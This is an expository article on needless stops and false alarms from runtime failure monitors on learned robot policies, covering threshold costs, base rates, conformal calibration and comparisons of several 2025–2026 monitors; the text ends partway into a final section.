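# False alarms and needless stops in robots: the cost of cautious fallback triggers

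## What a needless stop is, and how to count its cost

Many robots now run on a learned policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements. The program is usually a neural network, and it learns from training examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such a policy can work well in the conditions its training covered and fail without warning outside them, so engineers often pair it with a *monitor*, software or hardware that computes a score while the robot runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. The alarm hands control to a *fallback*, a simpler action such as stopping, pulling over, resetting or asking a person. This arrangement is much older than machine learning. Chemical plants shut down when pressure gets too high, cockpit systems warn pilots of rising ground, and factory presses halt when someone opens a guard.

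Any such monitor can miss real trouble or stop a machine that was doing fine. Needless stops attract less attention than accidents because each one causes only a small loss. A robotaxi blocks a lane for some minutes, a robot arm puts down a part it was about to place, or a production line waits for a technician. Across a whole fleet, the total loss can determine whether the robots are worth running. The stops also give people a reason to make the monitor less sensitive or switch it off.

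### A taxiing aircraft and its failure detector

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) describes a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that rolls along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. On one runway, in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline, and the aircraft steered off the edge.

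To find such cases, the researchers computed the set of positions, headings and lighting conditions from which the controller would take the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. They rendered images from inside and outside that set and trained another network on 240,000 of them to tell the difference. This network, which they call a failure detector, is the monitor. For each camera image, it estimates the probability that the image leads to a failure. Each time the probability reaches a set value, the fallback cuts the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second, until the aircraft stops. The system ran at 25 images a second, so an unbroken series of alarms would take 20 seconds to stop the aircraft.

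The aircraft's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which engineers expect its normal controller to work. The monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds the *threshold*. A *missed detection* occurs when the aircraft leaves its envelope, or heads for a failure, and no alarm comes in time. If the fallback takes up to 20 seconds, an alarm at the runway's edge comes too late. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the condition the monitor is meant to detect is absent. A *nuisance stop* is a stop that brought no benefit, either because the alarm was false or because the robot would have coped with a real condition. *Availability* is the share of the time people need the robot during which it can work.

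### A correct alarm can still cause a needless stop

False alarms and nuisance stops coincide in easy cases, but an accurate alarm can also cause a needless stop when the monitor detects something other than a coming failure. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested monitors of this kind. One flagged any image on which the network's position estimate was wrong by more than a set amount. From some states the error was large, so the flag was accurate, but the aircraft stayed on the runway; the researchers suspect that the steering compensated for the bad estimates along the way. From other states the estimates were close to the truth and the aircraft still ended up off the edge. Another monitor, which compared five separately trained copies of the network and flagged disagreement, did no better. It flagged safe states near the middle of the range and missed states where the copies agreed on a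 wrong answer.

The first monitor's harmless flags are true alarms if the monitor is meant to detect large estimation errors, but false alarms if it is meant to detect coming failures. A stop would be a nuisance either way, because the aircraft needed no help.

Unfamiliar lighting can also trigger a needless stop. At night, an aircraft that steers by camera was unsafe from some starting states because darkness hid the centreline. But darkness also hid the misleading side marking, so the aircraft taxied safely from a starting state that had sent it off the runway in the morning. In that case, a monitor for unfamiliar lighting would have correctly detected the change but intervened unnecessarily.

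The researchers could sort these cases because a simulator can rerun a trial from the same starting conditions with the monitor off. On a real road, an operator sees only what happened after the stop, so deciding whether it was a nuisance means estimating what the robot would otherwise have done, for instance by replaying the recorded data in simulation. The number of nuisance stops is therefore an estimate, although the total number of stops can be counted directly. An operator under pressure to reduce stops will find it easy to believe that the robot would have coped.

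### Robots that freeze with no alarm at all

A robot can also stop needlessly without any monitor. The best-known form is the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause studied in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner, the program that chooses its path, classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then halts or makes unnecessary evasive moves, although a workable path typically exists, as Trautman notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013).

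One cause of needless stops is that the planner predicts each person's movement separately. Each prediction becomes more uncertain the further ahead it reaches, and soon the areas where somebody might be cover the whole floor. Trautman argued that better prediction is not enough, since the planner can freeze even when it has every individual's exact path. People who walk shoulder to shoulder leave no gap in their predicted paths, and the planner does not account for people making room, so the robot has to go around them. This can be dangerous. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of everyone's way.

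*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports 488 completed runs through lunchtime crowds in that cafeteria, at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that treated people as obstacles with fixed intentions behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that modelled how people and the robot make way for each other. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably changed how the crowd behaved, though the researchers tried to keep this the same for all the planners.

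Moving a monitor's threshold does not help a frozen planner, because no alarm caused the stop. The planner's model of people has to change instead. Some cases fall between a frozen planner and a monitored stop. For example, a safety filter is software that adjusts each command so that the robot keeps a minimum clearance. *BubbleCBF* (2026) describes how one kind of filter can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle. The permitted forward speed shrinks with the clearance until the robot stops at the margin, and it stays there if the steering command does not turn it away. *FORMULA* (2026) reports similar stalls in narrow passages, where cautious limits block a movement that the robot could have made. Its method detects a stall when safety penalties dominate and speed is close to zero, then shifts the robot's target slightly until the robot comes free. To passers-by, all these robots look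 the same as one that a monitor stopped. A count of alarms misses them and therefore understates the number of needless standstills.

### One threshold, two errors

Safe and dangerous situations produce overlapping scores because the detector gives a few safe images high scores and a few dangerous ones low scores. Any threshold therefore misclassifies some cases. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also flags more harmless cases.

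In the aircraft study, with the threshold at a probability of 0.5, the detector missed 2.0% of the images that led to failure and misclassified 5.7% of all images, averaged over five runways in evening light. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 0.019, which they chose using a separate set of failure images so that the detector would miss only 0.5% of them. On the evening test images, the detector now missed 0.8% of those that led to failure but misclassified 10.2% of all images. Because misses fell, the whole increase in errors came from false alarms. The worst results were for San Francisco's runway, which was not in the training data. In clear weather, the detector missed only 0.1% of the images there that led to failure, but it gave a false alarm on more than a quarter of all images.

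Only a better detector reduces false alarms and missed failures at once, and there is a limit to how much a detector can improve. The detector's mistakes clustered at the border of the dangerous set, where two nearly identical images can lead to opposite outcomes. Engineers of other robots often have few or no recorded failures, so they set the threshold on successful runs, which has its own problems.

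### When a stop is worth its cost

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability, given everything the monitor measures, that harm is coming unless the robot stops. C_false is the cost of stopping when no harm was coming, such as lost time, an annoyed passenger, a technician's trip, or sometimes a collision from behind. C_miss is the extra cost of carrying on instead of stopping when harm was coming. It is smaller when stopping would have averted only part of the harm.

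The expected penalty for stopping is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected penalty for carrying on is p × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

and solving for p gives the rule: stop when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a needless stop costs $10 and a missed hazard $10,000. Under the rule, the robot should stop whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1%. Of the alarms that only just cross that limit, roughly 999 in 1,000 will be needless, but stopping for them is still cheaper. A high share of needless stops therefore doesn't prove that the monitor is badly set. When C_miss is much larger than C_false, the limit is close to C_false / C_miss, so an operator who puts the cost of a needless stop ten times higher will set the limit nearly ten times higher. An operator who counts only its own losses can set the limit too high or too low, because drivers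 stuck behind a halted robotaxi bear part of C_false and an injured pedestrian bears most of C_miss.

C_false also varies by location. It is small for a halt on an empty taxiway but may be large for one in a motorway lane, so a single threshold for all places is a compromise. Frequent false alarms also make people slower to act on true ones, a harm that is not visible in any single stop. Averaging the same comparison over a deployment gives a break-even false-alarm rate, at which acting on alarms and ignoring them have the same cost.

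The rule also needs p to be a real probability, but many monitors output a score that only ranks situations from safe to risky. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, a company preprint that tests robot arms in simulation, trained a collision predictor with and without a term that pushes its predicted probabilities towards the observed frequencies. Without the term, it ranked situations almost as well, scoring 0.87 instead of 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.14 instead of 0.04. Even the smaller gap, 4 percentage points, is too large for applying a limit of 0.1%.

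### How rare events fill the log with needless stops

The *base rate* is how often the dangerous condition occurs, whether or not an alarm sounds. When it is very low, most stops are needless, even with an excellent monitor.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles each drives 10 hours a day. Each vehicle's monitor runs 10 checks a second, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million per check. The fleet then runs 1,000 × 10 × 3,600 × 10 = 360 million checks a day and makes about 360 false stops. If one real event occurs per 10,000 vehicle-hours, the fleet meets one event a day, and a monitor that catches 95% of them produces 0.95 justified stops a day. About 0.26% of the 360.95 daily stops are therefore justified.

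Each vehicle stops falsely only about once in three days, but the dispatcher sees about 380 needless stops for every useful one. By the cost rule, the monitor is worth using on average if a missed event is worse than about 380 needless stops. That is plausible if the event is a collision with a pedestrian, and much less so if it is a scraped bumper. For half the stops to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to be under three in a billion per check.

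The calculation treats every false alarm as a separate stop, but false alarms tend to come in runs. Camera images a tenth of a second apart are almost the same, so a score that crosses the threshold in one will probably cross it in the next. If a typical run lasts two seconds, or 20 checks, the 360 false alarms cause 18 stops, and the justified share of stops rises to about 5%. The false alarm rate per check is the same in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell from that rate alone how often the vehicle will stop.

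Because errors are correlated, requiring two alarms in a row does little to prevent false stops. If checks were independent, the requirement would turn one in a million into one in a million million, and the fleet would see a false stop once in seven or eight years. With two-second bursts, it removes almost none. Waiting longer than two seconds would remove many of them, but would delay the response to a real emergency by that long. Misses are correlated too. A hazard that goes undetected in one image will probably go undetected in the next, so ten checks a second are far from ten independent chances to detect it. Errors also cluster by place. At the strict threshold, the aircraft detector misjudged about 1% of evening images on one of its training runways and almost 30% in San Francisco. A fleet with a similar pattern would stop repeatedly at the same few junctions, and its average rate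 would not reflect what people living there experience.

### What a deployer can report

The simplest measure is stops per hour or per mile, counting each stop separately whatever its cause. California has moved towards this measure by requiring companies to report more data. The state's Public Utilities Commission, the CPUC (2024), began to require robotaxi operators to report "stoppage events", which a CPUC decision describes as situations where vehicles "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that add system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and miles travelled to the data that companies must supply. The rule text, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a company applying to deploy vehicles that can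 drive without human backup to submit its test mileage and every braking event and immobilization from the previous 12 months. Dividing the immobilizations by the miles gives a stop rate, but it includes both needed and needless stops.

Time to recover should be reported alongside the number of false stops. If each of the 360 false stops a day in the illustrative fleet lasted 10 minutes, the fleet would lose 60 of its 10,000 daily vehicle-hours, and availability would still be 99.4% despite 360 blocked lanes a day. Thirty-six stops of 100 minutes each would give the same availability but very different complaints. An average can hide a few long recoveries, so reports should include the longest recovery times and the median, as well as the share of stops that needed a person on site.

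Zhong and colleagues also insist on reporting fallback frequency alongside collision rate. Their fallback escalates through four steps (stop, back up to an earlier safe state, plan again, call a human operator), and they want reports to include how often the robot reaches each one. Their results on simulated arm tasks show why. Each row covers 600 episodes, and the "shield" is a set of fixed safety checks that rejects actions before the robot carries them out.

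| Configuration in Zhong and colleagues | Task success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With simple geometric shield | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| With full model-based shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full shield plus learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice among candidate actions, with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

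The full shield prevented 14 collisions per 100 episodes and added 5 stuck episodes. On those two measures alone, it is worth having unless a stuck robot is almost three times as bad as a collision. Human interventions also fell, from 21% to 15%, so here the extra caution did not simply move work onto people. Adding the learned ranking brought both collisions and stuck episodes below the unshielded level, which no change of threshold could have done. The random chooser had less than half the collision rate of the unshielded policy, but it finished fewer than a third of its tasks.

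## Setting the alarm threshold for a learned robot policy

Chakraborty and colleagues got their failure examples from a simulator, but teams with a real robot arm seldom have as many. Making an arm fail on purpose can damage it and whatever is nearby, and nobody can list in advance every way it might go wrong. Many recent monitors for learned policies therefore learn only from successful runs, and their score rises as a new run departs from the pattern of those runs.

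Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set an alarm threshold from as few as 19 successful runs, with a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate. Robots in use often violate the conditions this guarantee depends on, and the method does not limit missed detections.

### From successful runs to a threshold

The usual version is split conformal prediction. It is called "split" because the runs used to set the threshold are separate from the data used to train the monitor. The method has five steps.

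1. Run the robot on its task, under the conditions in which it will work, and keep N successful runs.
2. For each run, note the highest score that the monitor gave at any moment.
3. Choose a level α, the share of successful runs on which a false alarm is acceptable, such as 5%.
4. Sort the N maxima from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This value is the threshold.
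5. In use, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

Because of step 2, the false-alarm rate here is the share of successful runs whose highest score exceeds the threshold, however many checks the monitor makes per run.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If a new successful run differs from the N recorded ones only by chance, the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the N + 1 runs is equally likely. The new run's maximum score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the joint ranking, and the position chosen in step 4 leaves at most α × (N + 1) places above the threshold. So the probability that a new successful run from the same conditions raises an alarm at any point is at most α. The argument doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores.

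The "+ 1" matters when N is small. With 20 runs and a 5% level, the rule picks the highest of the 20 maxima, which a new run exceeds with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. An engineer who takes the ordinary 95th percentile gets the second highest, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the uncorrected percentile for their monitor, so they treat its level as approximate. The rule also sets a minimum number of runs, because α cannot be smaller than 1/(N + 1). A 5% level requires at least 19 successful runs, a 1% level 99, and a 0.1% level 999.

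### Nineteen runs of a surgical robot

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform for robotic surgery. The policies picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation, and pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt on the physical robot. The monitor, FoMo-FD, contains a model trained on human demonstrations to predict which camera pictures would normally follow, given four recent images and the next four commanded movements. The score measures how far the actual picture is from those predictions.

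For each task, the researchers recorded 19 successful runs of the policy and chose a false-alarm level of 5%. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the 19th-lowest of the runs' maximum scores, which is the highest of them. A new successful run sets off an alarm only if its maximum is the highest of all 20, and the chance of that is exactly 1 in 20 if ties are impossible.

That 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the team might have recorded, but the robot's threshold comes from only one set. If those runs were unusually smooth, the threshold is too low and stays too low. The true false-alarm rate exceeds r only when all 19 runs' maximum scores fall below the score that a share r of successful runs would exceed. Each maximum does so with probability 1 − r, so the chance is (1 − r)^19. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%.

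Half of the teams that follow the procedure will get a false-alarm rate below 3.6%, and about one in seven will get a rate more than twice the level they chose. If a team calibrates four tasks this way, the chance that at least one ends up above 10% is about 44%. With 99 runs per task, where the threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum, the chance that a single task ends up above 10% falls to 2.5%.

Huang and colleagues then tested the monitor on 80 new successful runs and 320 failed ones. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it raised false alarms on 2 of the 80 successful runs (2.5%) and caught 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%). With so few successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 8.7%, so the result is consistent with the 5% level but is only weak evidence for it. Both false alarms came in the ring task, a rate of 10% over its 20 runs. When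 the researchers trained the model from four different random starting points, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and the detection rate 93.4%. The model with the 2.5% false-alarm rate is one of the four and did better than their average on both measures.

### Why FIPER waits for two scores to agree

Stopping a robot because an image is unfamiliar is needless if the robot can cope with it, as the aircraft that taxied safely at night did. FIPER, the monitor that Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore requires evidence from both the policy's input and its output before it raises an alarm.

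The input score measures how unfamiliar an observation is. The policy's image encoder processes each observation, and a network with fixed random weights converts the result into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small for familiar observations and larger for new ones.

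FIPER's output score measures how scattered the policy's proposed movements are. Policies of this type propose a different movement each time they are sampled, so FIPER draws between 30 and 256 short movement sequences for the same observation and computes their entropy. Entropy stays low when the samples form a few tight clusters and rises when they scatter. Simple spread would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces two tight clusters far apart, even though nothing is wrong.

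FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent time steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Scattered movements alone are weak evidence of failure because they also occur in successful runs, partly because the human demonstrators did things in different ways. Requiring both scores also means that if each has a false-alarm probability of at most α, the combination does too. If either score could trigger the alarm alone, the upper bound would be 2α. Process plants handle a similar choice by voting among sensors, for example by shutting down when two out of three agree.

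The researchers also compared three kinds of threshold:

- A constant threshold is the one from the five steps above, a single value for the whole run.
- A band follows the typical course of the score over a run. Some calibration runs supply the average curve, and others show how far a successful run strays from it at its worst moment. Since the band uses each run's worst moment, it can carry the same whole-run guarantee.
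- A per-step threshold treats each time step separately and asks only whether the score is unusual for that step.

The per-step threshold does not keep the guarantee because every step is another chance to raise an alarm. If a run had 50 independent steps with a 5% false-alarm rate each, 92% of successful runs would contain at least one false alarm. The true figure is lower because scores at neighbouring steps are similar, but the effect is still large in the results. The table gives averages over five tasks, with time to alarm as a share of the longest permitted run.

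| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| both scores are high | band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| both scores are high | per step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| either score is high | constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| either score is high | band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| either score is high | per step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

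If either score alone can trigger a stop and the threshold is set per step, the monitor stops nearly every run almost at once. This catches every failure but also stops runs that would have succeeded. The per-step threshold, a band around the average score curve, catches more failures than a constant threshold because scores usually start low. A constant threshold has to clear the highest normal peak anywhere in the run, so a score that is alarming at the start can pass below it. The band is also more prone to false alarms, since a successful run that does the subtasks in a new order departs from the average curve.

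The researchers prefer the per-step threshold with both scores because it does best on a measure that rewards early detection. Whether it suits an operator depends on how often the robot fails. Compared with the band, it catches 19 more of every 100 failures and stops 19 more of every 100 successful runs. If half of all runs fail, it adds one false alarm for each extra failure it catches. If a tenth fail, 100 runs bring 1.9 extra detections and 17.1 extra false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed failure is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, leaving aside the value of the earlier warning. Römer and colleagues similarly distinguish a warehouse, where a misplaced object is harmless and a person must check each alarm, from surgery or shared assembly work, where faster detection may justify more false alarms.

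The false-alarm rates in the table are above the levels the researchers set. Those levels ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, but the two thresholds that carry the guarantee gave false-alarm rates of 13% and 16% when averaged over them. About 70% of the 1,540 test runs took place under deliberately changed conditions, such as blocks of a new size or a rope twisted about its axis, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the input score and to set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate ones. They had ten such runs for each of the two real-robot tasks, too few to support any level below 1/11, or 9.1%.

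### Sentinel and the length of a run

FIPER's closest predecessor among monitors of the policy's output is STAC, part of a system called Sentinel. Agia (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents Sentinel as two detectors, each for a different kind of failure. STAC checks for erratic behaviour. When a policy plans several movements ahead and replans before finishing them, its plans overlap, and STAC measures how much the old and new plans disagree about the same future moments. The other detector is a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and it checks for runs that proceed smoothly without making progress.

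The original STAC adds up disagreement from the start of the run and compares the total with a constant threshold. Römer and colleagues found that this can raise accuracy but makes alarms much later. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so a total that only grows separates them largely by length. When they replaced the total with a window of 15 recent steps, STAC caught 52% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of successful runs. It had the most trouble on tasks with several valid routes, because plans made just before and just after the policy settles on a route differ greatly even though the disagreement is harmless.

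Huang and colleagues also built a monitor on the same idea from a general-purpose vision-language model with eight billion parameters, and gave it written descriptions of the task and its failures. It answered only yes or no, so it had no threshold to calibrate. Using the wrist camera, it flagged 13 of the 20 successful runs in the ring task and caught 18% of all failures. A larger model or better instructions might do better, but an operator who found the monitor too sensitive would have to rewrite the instructions and test again.

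### The 2026 monitors side by side

The newest monitors are for generalist policies, large networks that can handle many tasks and some situations their training did not cover. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) train two copies of such a policy on the same data in a different order. Their score, VFD, measures how strongly the copies disagree while they generate a movement.

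Averaged over simulated and real tasks, VFD reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no false alarm. It raised false alarms on 19% of successful runs, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. The best competing method, which only measures how unfamiliar observations are, had a balanced accuracy of 64% and raised false alarms on 42% of successful runs. On the real robot, using four copies instead of two raised VFD's balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but increased the added time per computation from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

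| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Delay | Runs behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began | 320 failed and 80 successful test runs; 19 calibration runs per task |
| VFD, two copies | about 63% | 19% | a little over a third of the longest run | 20 calibration runs per task, 10 on the real robot; at least three repetitions of each experiment |
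| FIPER, both scores, per-step threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the longest run | 1,540 test runs; 50 calibration runs per simulated task, 10 per real task |

The VFD delay is an estimate calculated from VFD's published accuracy scores. The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because each team chose its own tasks and its own ways of making the robot fail. Huang and colleagues induced 230 of their 320 failures, for instance by overlaying blood on the image or making the gripper let go. FoMo-FD caught 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. The lower figure is closer to what a hospital would see.

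A few of FIPER's 1,540 runs can also noticeably change its average false-alarm rate. The average weights all five tasks equally, and two of them have only 20 test runs each. In one of these, folding a rope into a pretzel shape, one more false alarm among the ten successful runs would raise the average by two percentage points.

Used alone, FIPER's movement-scatter score varied in performance between tests. It had a balanced accuracy of 74% in the 2025 tests and 61% in the 2026 tests from the same laboratory. In the surgical tests it gave no false alarms but caught only 29% of failures.

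Robot-WATCHDOG's figures are hard to compare with these because Rolland and colleagues count individual time steps. Their monitor follows the objects on the table and flags movements and arrangements that differ from the demonstrations, such as a cup in the wrong place. It flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps with the level at 5%, and only 10% to 15% with the level at 99%. The mismatch arises partly because the level refers to whole runs, not steps. A single flagged step stops a run, so a small share of flagged steps can mean few stops or many.

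One of their comparisons shows the difference between a better detector and a more sensitive one. They tested a learned version of their monitor with and without information about how the objects relate to each other. In a table-setting task, this information raised detection from 55% to 84% and slightly lowered the false-alarm rate, to about 8% of normal steps. In a task of sorting waste from a moving belt, it raised detection from 59% to 82% but also raised false alarms from 7% to 20%. The waste-sorting result resembles the effect of lowering the alarm threshold, so only the table-setting result suggests a better detector.

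### Failures, changed conditions and long service

The five steps don't use failed runs, so the guarantee holds even for a useless score. A monitor that drew random numbers would still meet its false-alarm limit. Huang and colleagues tested a score that was close to random, based on how uncertain their model's predictions were. Using the fixed camera, it raised one false alarm in 80 successful runs and caught 5 of 320 failures. With the same camera, FoMo-FD raised no false alarms but caught only 46% of failures. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier who quotes only a low false-alarm rate.

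The guarantee doesn't cover detection delay either. FoMo-FD's delay averaged 0.98 seconds, but it was 0.07 seconds when blood covered the camera and 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unusual place. Whether 3.4 seconds is soon enough depends on how quickly the failure does harm and how long the fallback takes.

The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, which happens often on a working robot. After a new gripper, a moved camera or a policy update, the old calibration runs no longer represent the current system. Calibrating on human demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues found that successful runs by their policies had typical scores 2% to 8% lower than human demonstrations, with less variation. A threshold set on the demonstrations would have been too high for the policy, causing fewer false alarms and more missed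 failures than intended. Robot-WATCHDOG sets its threshold from demonstrations, so its false-alarm rate does not carry over to a policy's own runs.

The number of false stops also depends on how many tasks the robot runs. A packing arm that does 200 tasks a day with a monitor calibrated at exactly 5% will stop needlessly about ten times a day. If its monitor is among the one in seven with a false alarm rate above 10%, it will stop needlessly more than 20 times a day until somebody recalibrates it. An operator who wants no more than one false stop a week needs a level of 1 in 1,400, which takes at least 1,399 successful calibration runs, or about a week of production. The threshold would then be the highest score from that week, and the monitor would miss any failure that scored lower.

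Recalibrating the threshold from ordinary production data would make the monitor stop the robot more often each time. When the monitor stops a run, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded, so it is left out of the record of successes. The highest score in every remaining run is below the old threshold, so a new threshold based on those scores must be lower still. To avoid this, the operator has to let some flagged runs continue under supervision and add the ones that succeed to the record.

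### Calibrating on faults instead

A designer who has examples of faults can use the same procedure to limit missed faults instead of false alarms. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) did this in an earlier system for a taxiing aircraft, described in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. They used model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out only the start of each plan. Their controller always keeps a fallback plan ready that does not rely on the learned perception system. A monitor triggers the fallback when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate, and conformal prediction sets the threshold so that such errors rarely go undetected. They tested the design in a photo-realistic taxiing simulator.

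The designer can adjust this trigger's sensitivity by changing the controller's tolerance for perception errors or the permitted rate of missed faults. A controller built to withstand larger errors needs the fallback less often, but it has to keep wider margins at all times, even though perception works the great majority of the time. With 19 recorded faults and a 5% limit on misses, the threshold is just below the lowest of the 19 fault scores. A single fault with a low score can therefore lower the threshold a lot, and this calibration does not limit how many fault-free runs then raise an alarm.

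A team with recordings of both successes and faults can compute a threshold from each. If the threshold from the faults is higher than the one from the successes, any value between them keeps both false alarms and missed faults within their limits, under the conditions of the recordings. If it is lower, no threshold meets both limits, and the team has to find a better score or accept more errors of one kind.

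## When a needless reset costs more than a failed attempt

Calibration controls how often a monitor stops runs that were going well, but not how much time and work each stop takes. When a monitor stops a robot arm halfway through a task, the arm has to return to its starting position, somebody has to put the objects back, and the robot needs another attempt, which may fail too. The stop saves the operator time if the run was going to fail, but if it was going to succeed, the operator loses a good run and has to do a needless reset.

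*RESCUE*, a 2026 paper by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, compared the costs of needless resets and failed attempts for two simulated robot policies. For policies that already succeeded on most runs, it found no monitor worth acting on if every alarm led to a reset. This result assumes a particular cost for a reset and that failures do no damage. Changing either assumption can reverse it.

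### Restarting a run from the same moment

The two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers recorded 1,562 simulated runs, of which 262 failed. Most of their analysis concerns LIBERO-Plus, a set of tabletop tasks under altered conditions such as sensor noise. Each policy did 481 runs there; OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 and π0.5 failed 55. In another 300 runs, the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding random errors to its movements. The remaining 300 runs used unaltered conditions.

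Every 8 or 10 steps, the program saved the complete state of the simulated robot, its surroundings and the policy. The researchers restored 10,083 of these states and ran them forward 128,340 times in all. In some restarts the policy carried on. In others the arm first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze, lowered and opened its gripper if the gripper was closed on something, and lifted before the policy resumed control. Small random disturbances made the restarts differ. Restarting did not reset the time limit, so a run restored at step 100 had only 120 of its 220 steps left.

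A saved state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of its chance of success reached 50%. When the policy carried on alone, only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed runs contained a recoverable state. With the script as an alternative, 34 did. But for the weakened policy, the script reduced the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failed runs with moderate movement errors, and from 51 to 41 of 87 with larger errors. The researchers concluded that whether a state is recoverable depends on both the robot's situation and the fallback.

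### The break-even false-alarm rate

The researchers calculated the cost from the logs rather than simulating resets. They measured it in units of one reset and assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset. In the calculation, the robot tries again after each reset, with its usual chance of success, until it completes the task.

The operator has to reset after a failed run in any case, so stopping it early saves only the robot time that was left. A false alarm adds a reset that nobody needed, plus the cost of doing the task again. The break-even false-alarm rate f*, counted here as a share of otherwise successful runs, is

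f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never),

where Δ = 1 + c × (t_fa − T_s).

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for too long.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | share of failing runs on which the monitor raises an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | cost of one time step, in resets | 0.1 / 97 = 0.00103 |
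| T_f | average length of a failing run, in steps | 220 |
| t_d | average step of the alarm in failing runs | 133.0 |
| t_fa | average step of the alarm in falsely stopped runs | 61.9 |
| T_s | average length the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116.0 |
| C_never | expected cost per completed task if nobody acts on alarms | 0.2972 |

Stopping a failing run at step 133 saves 87 steps, or 0.0897 resets. A false alarm costs one reset minus the 54 steps that the stopped run did not use, so Δ is 0.944. The operator also has to pay 0.297 on average to complete the task from a fresh start, which brings the cost of a false alarm to 1.241 resets. It takes about 14 stopped failures to pay for one false alarm. Since p / (1 − p) is 0.159, there are only about 16 failing runs for every 100 successful ones, and the formula gives

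f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 0.0101, or 1.01%.

The monitor's measured false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had set its threshold for 5% on separate validation runs. In 1,000 attempts, it would cut short about 121 failing runs, saving the equivalent of 11 resets, but it would also stop about 63 good runs, losing the equivalent of 78. Acting on its alarms added the equivalent of 0.0835 resets per completed task, an increase of 28% (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139 resets). For π0.5, the same kind of monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, but its measured rate was 7.04%.

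With a cost of 1.241 resets for a false alarm and 0.0897 for an ignored failure, the general cost rule justifies a reset only if the alarm is right at least 93% of the time. About two in three of the first monitor's alarms were correct, well below that threshold.

### Even a perfect detector has little room

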